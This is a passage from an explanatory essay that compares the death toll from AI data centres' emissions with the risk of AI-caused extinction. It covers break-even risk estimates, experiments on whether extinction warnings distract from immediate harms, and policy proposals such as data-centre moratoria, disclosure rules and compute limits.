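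Warming also mostly kills people who gain little from AI, which is unfair. Giving their deaths more weight could account for this, but each would have to count more than five times as much as a death in an extinction before the harm from data centres' emissions outweighed the extinction risk, using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Extinction would also be unfair, because a few companies are taking the risk and nearly everyone who would die has had no say in it.

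Meeting duties to people harmed now often takes few resources. Fitting filters to a turbine, for example, takes almost nothing away from work on AI safety, so in this case there is no need to choose between the two.

### Future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent all future lives. Longtermists, who hold that the interests of future people matter greatly in deciding what to do now, think the loss of those future lives is the main reason to prevent it. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, with about 130 million births a year, roughly as today. Counting those 130 billion extra lives lowers the break-even risk from 0.07% to 0.004% (about 1 in 25,000) for data centres, and from 5% to about 0.3% for the AI industrial revolution.

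Whether to count future lives is a question of values. Some philosophers think it is terrible to kill people but no loss to anyone if more people never exist. On that view, the original sums don't change. Others accept that future people count, but don't trust anyone to predict how today's choices will affect them in a thousand years.

Even someone who cares much more about the present than the future can have reason to reject a small risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an imaginary planner who decides whether to develop transformative AI. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year, so a benefit in 50 years counts for less than a quarter of the same benefit today. Even under the very optimistic assumption that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, the planner goes ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The threshold is this low because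 the planner is fairly averse to risk and each extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich.

If nobody can stop AI development, the planner would give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to remove the risk, even using a probability as low as LeCun's. But this assumes that the money would make AI safe for certain, and no available spending can guarantee that. The result therefore estimates what safety would be worth, but not how much of it the world could buy.

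### Two risks that rise together

AI's emissions and the risk of AI takeover both depend on how capable AI becomes, but the break-even sums treat them as independent. The large warming figures require AI that transforms the economy, and such AI is also more likely to escape human control. If AI proves less capable than expected, investors will probably pay for fewer data centres, and the risk of a takeover will fall too.

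This affects Hattiangadi and colleagues' argument that the climate should come first because AGI is far off. Suppose AI's emissions would kill 400 million people if AI transforms the economy and 5.6 million if it doesn't, and that a takeover is possible only in the first case. The next table shows how likely extinction would have to be, if AI transforms the economy, for its expected deaths to equal those from warming.

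| Chance that AI becomes transformative | Expected deaths from warming | Break-even risk if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 203 million | 5% |
| 10% | 45 million | 5.5% |
| 1% | 9.5 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 73% |

Cutting the chance of transformative AI from 50% to 10% barely changes the break-even risk, because it reduces the expected harm on both sides by nearly the same proportion. Doubts about AGI strongly favour the climate side only when that chance is around 1% or less, though Hattiangadi and colleagues may well put it that low. The expected deaths from AI's emissions are then only about 6 to 10 million, and they exceed the expected deaths from AI extinction largely because extinction has become so unlikely. Climate change as a whole could still be one of the world's worst problems, but for reasons that have little to do with AI.

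Hattiangadi and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. They worry about the race to build AGI, which can burn a lot of gas even if nobody succeeds. Companies might keep building for years because they wrongly believe that AGI is close, and some of the gas plants would keep running after the boom ended. Emissions could therefore be higher than the data-centre estimate if AI disappoints. This could hardly lead to 0.8°C of warming, though, because investors would have to keep funding the unsuccessful race for most of the century.

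The table leaves out AI-made weapons, which may not need transformative AI. Including them would strengthen the extinction side. The table also assumes that governments do little about emissions even as AI makes the world rich. If they held warming to 2°C, AI would add no warming by 2100 in the model by Ye, Tol and Wang, and the break-even risk would be close to zero.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

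Someone who thinks extinction deserves more concern could still want less talk about it, if that talk draws attention away from problems people could solve now. Richards and colleagues share this worry. They are willing for research on existential risk to continue, but don't want it to rank alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

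*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Participants in the third experiment gave all three ratings.

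The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, this rating should have fallen.

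One result in the second experiment did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. People who read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the same allowance this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

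The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about AI's other harms. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because participants can rate two problems as very serious without having to divide limited money between them, as a government must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The immediate harms in the experiments were also things like bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the results provide little evidence about whether fear of AI draws attention away from climate change.

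For institutions, some of the best evidence comes from 2023, when extinction warnings first became big news:

- President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most extreme dangers.
- In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. In 2021 it had given the group $570,000 over five years.
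- Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings. After allowing for interest in AI generally, searches about existential risk went with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. For most topics there was no clear link.
- At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to existential risk, which does look like crowding out.

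Nobody knows what funders and governments would have done without the warnings, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it makes a large distraction effect less likely, at least among problems caused by AI.

In the autumn of 2026, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate prompted several writers to publish articles about AI's emissions that many people might otherwise not have read. Campaigners had already been making progress. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that delays and refusals held up at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Conservative Republicans were more likely than moderate ones to oppose a data centre in their area. In June more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress to halt construction of the largest data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from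 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Extinction warnings may also hold less attention than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that such warnings had not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wrote before the September warnings, which reached far more people, but their findings suggest that people who fear extinction have a practical reason to work with those campaigning on nearer harms.

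### Policies that serve both aims

Sanders's bill is an attempt to build that alliance. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. Those laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to protect "the future of humanity" among other things, and ensure that new data centres don't worsen climate change or raise household electricity bills. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduces another proposal, a Limits to AI Act, aimed at threats to both humanity and the natural world.

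Building data centres more slowly would, in principle, help with both problems. Fewer gas plants would open before cleaner power was available, and researchers would have more time to learn how to control AI before it became more capable. But if the shortest forecasts are right and AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, halting construction now might be too late, because companies could use the data centres they already have.

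Nat Purser, a policy advocate, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a US moratorium on data centres would move construction abroad. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Data centre capacity in the Middle East may more than triple in five years. If companies trained the same models abroad, the risk of an AI takeover would be no lower and American regulators would have less influence. Emissions could also rise. The average US grid emits 370 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. If the work moved to a grid that emits 600 grams, the moratorium would increase emissions once more than about 62% of the work had moved.

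The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Purser replies that this would use up America's influence over the chip supply on matters such as union jobs instead of on negotiating international safety rules. Purser also thinks that tying so many causes together makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them and could turn AI safety into a left-wing issue. But a bill with something for each group may also win support that no group could get alone.

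Disclosure has fewer drawbacks. Sanders's bill would require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions. This would fill many of the gaps that now force researchers to estimate AI's footprint from server shipments. It would also show regulators where companies have concentrated the most computing power, but regulators couldn't tell from electricity use whether the chips are training a dangerous model or making videos. To learn that, they would also need companies to report what they are training and how it performs in safety tests.

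Whether a limit on computing reduces both risks depends on what it limits. People worried about takeover often want to limit the largest training runs, because these produce the most capable models. But most of AI's electricity goes on running models, so this would do little directly for the climate. A cap on electricity would help the climate but do little to prevent takeover, because energy per task is falling so fast that companies could stay under the cap and still do far more computing. Limiting the total number of advanced chips would help with both problems, but it would be the hardest policy to agree on and enforce.

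### Where the aims conflict

The clearest conflict is over clean power. Purser suggests that data centres could help pay for new clean power plants, batteries and transmission lines, and notes that the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, has backed a nuclear project for the first time to power a data centre. But companies are short of electricity, so any new source lets them build faster.

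Suppose a company can build either one gigawatt of data centres on gas, at 500 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, or three gigawatts on a mostly clean supply, at 100 grams. At full use, the first option emits about 4.4 million tonnes a year and the second 2.6 million. The second is better for the climate, but it triples the computing power available for building more capable AI. If the company built six gigawatts on the cleaner supply, emissions would also be higher than with the gas option, so both the climate problem and the AI problem would be worse.

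In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, a 2°C limit makes AI a better investment, so climate policy could also speed up AI more broadly. The effect is small unless AI starts an industrial revolution. The researchers count faster AI development as a benefit of climate policy. Someone who fears an AI takeover would see it as a reason to pass AI safety laws alongside climate laws, but hardly as a reason to allow more warming.

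Governments can manage these conflicts by using separate rules for separate problems. A carbon price or a turbine filter cuts pollution no matter what the data centre is used for, and safety tests before release apply even if its electricity is clean. Sanders's bill separates the problems in part. A wind-powered data centre could meet the bill's climate condition, but the AI products it ran would still need federal approval.

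Climate researchers face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide what to study. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* argues that dangers from AI may arrive sooner than many effects of climate change. It outlines three broad scenarios for AI's future and discusses how climate researchers might change the way they choose projects, communicate with the public and train graduate students. It also suggests working with AI safety researchers, but doesn't recommend any single response.

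Such planning makes sense even for someone who doubts the forecasts. If AI may soon automate much of climate modelling, a doctoral student might choose to learn fieldwork as well. Dropping long-term climate research altogether would be a mistake, because its results will matter most if AI turns out to be of little help in dealing with warming. Cutting emissions now is useful in nearly every scenario, because CO2 emitted today will still be warming the planet long after people know which forecasts about AI were right.
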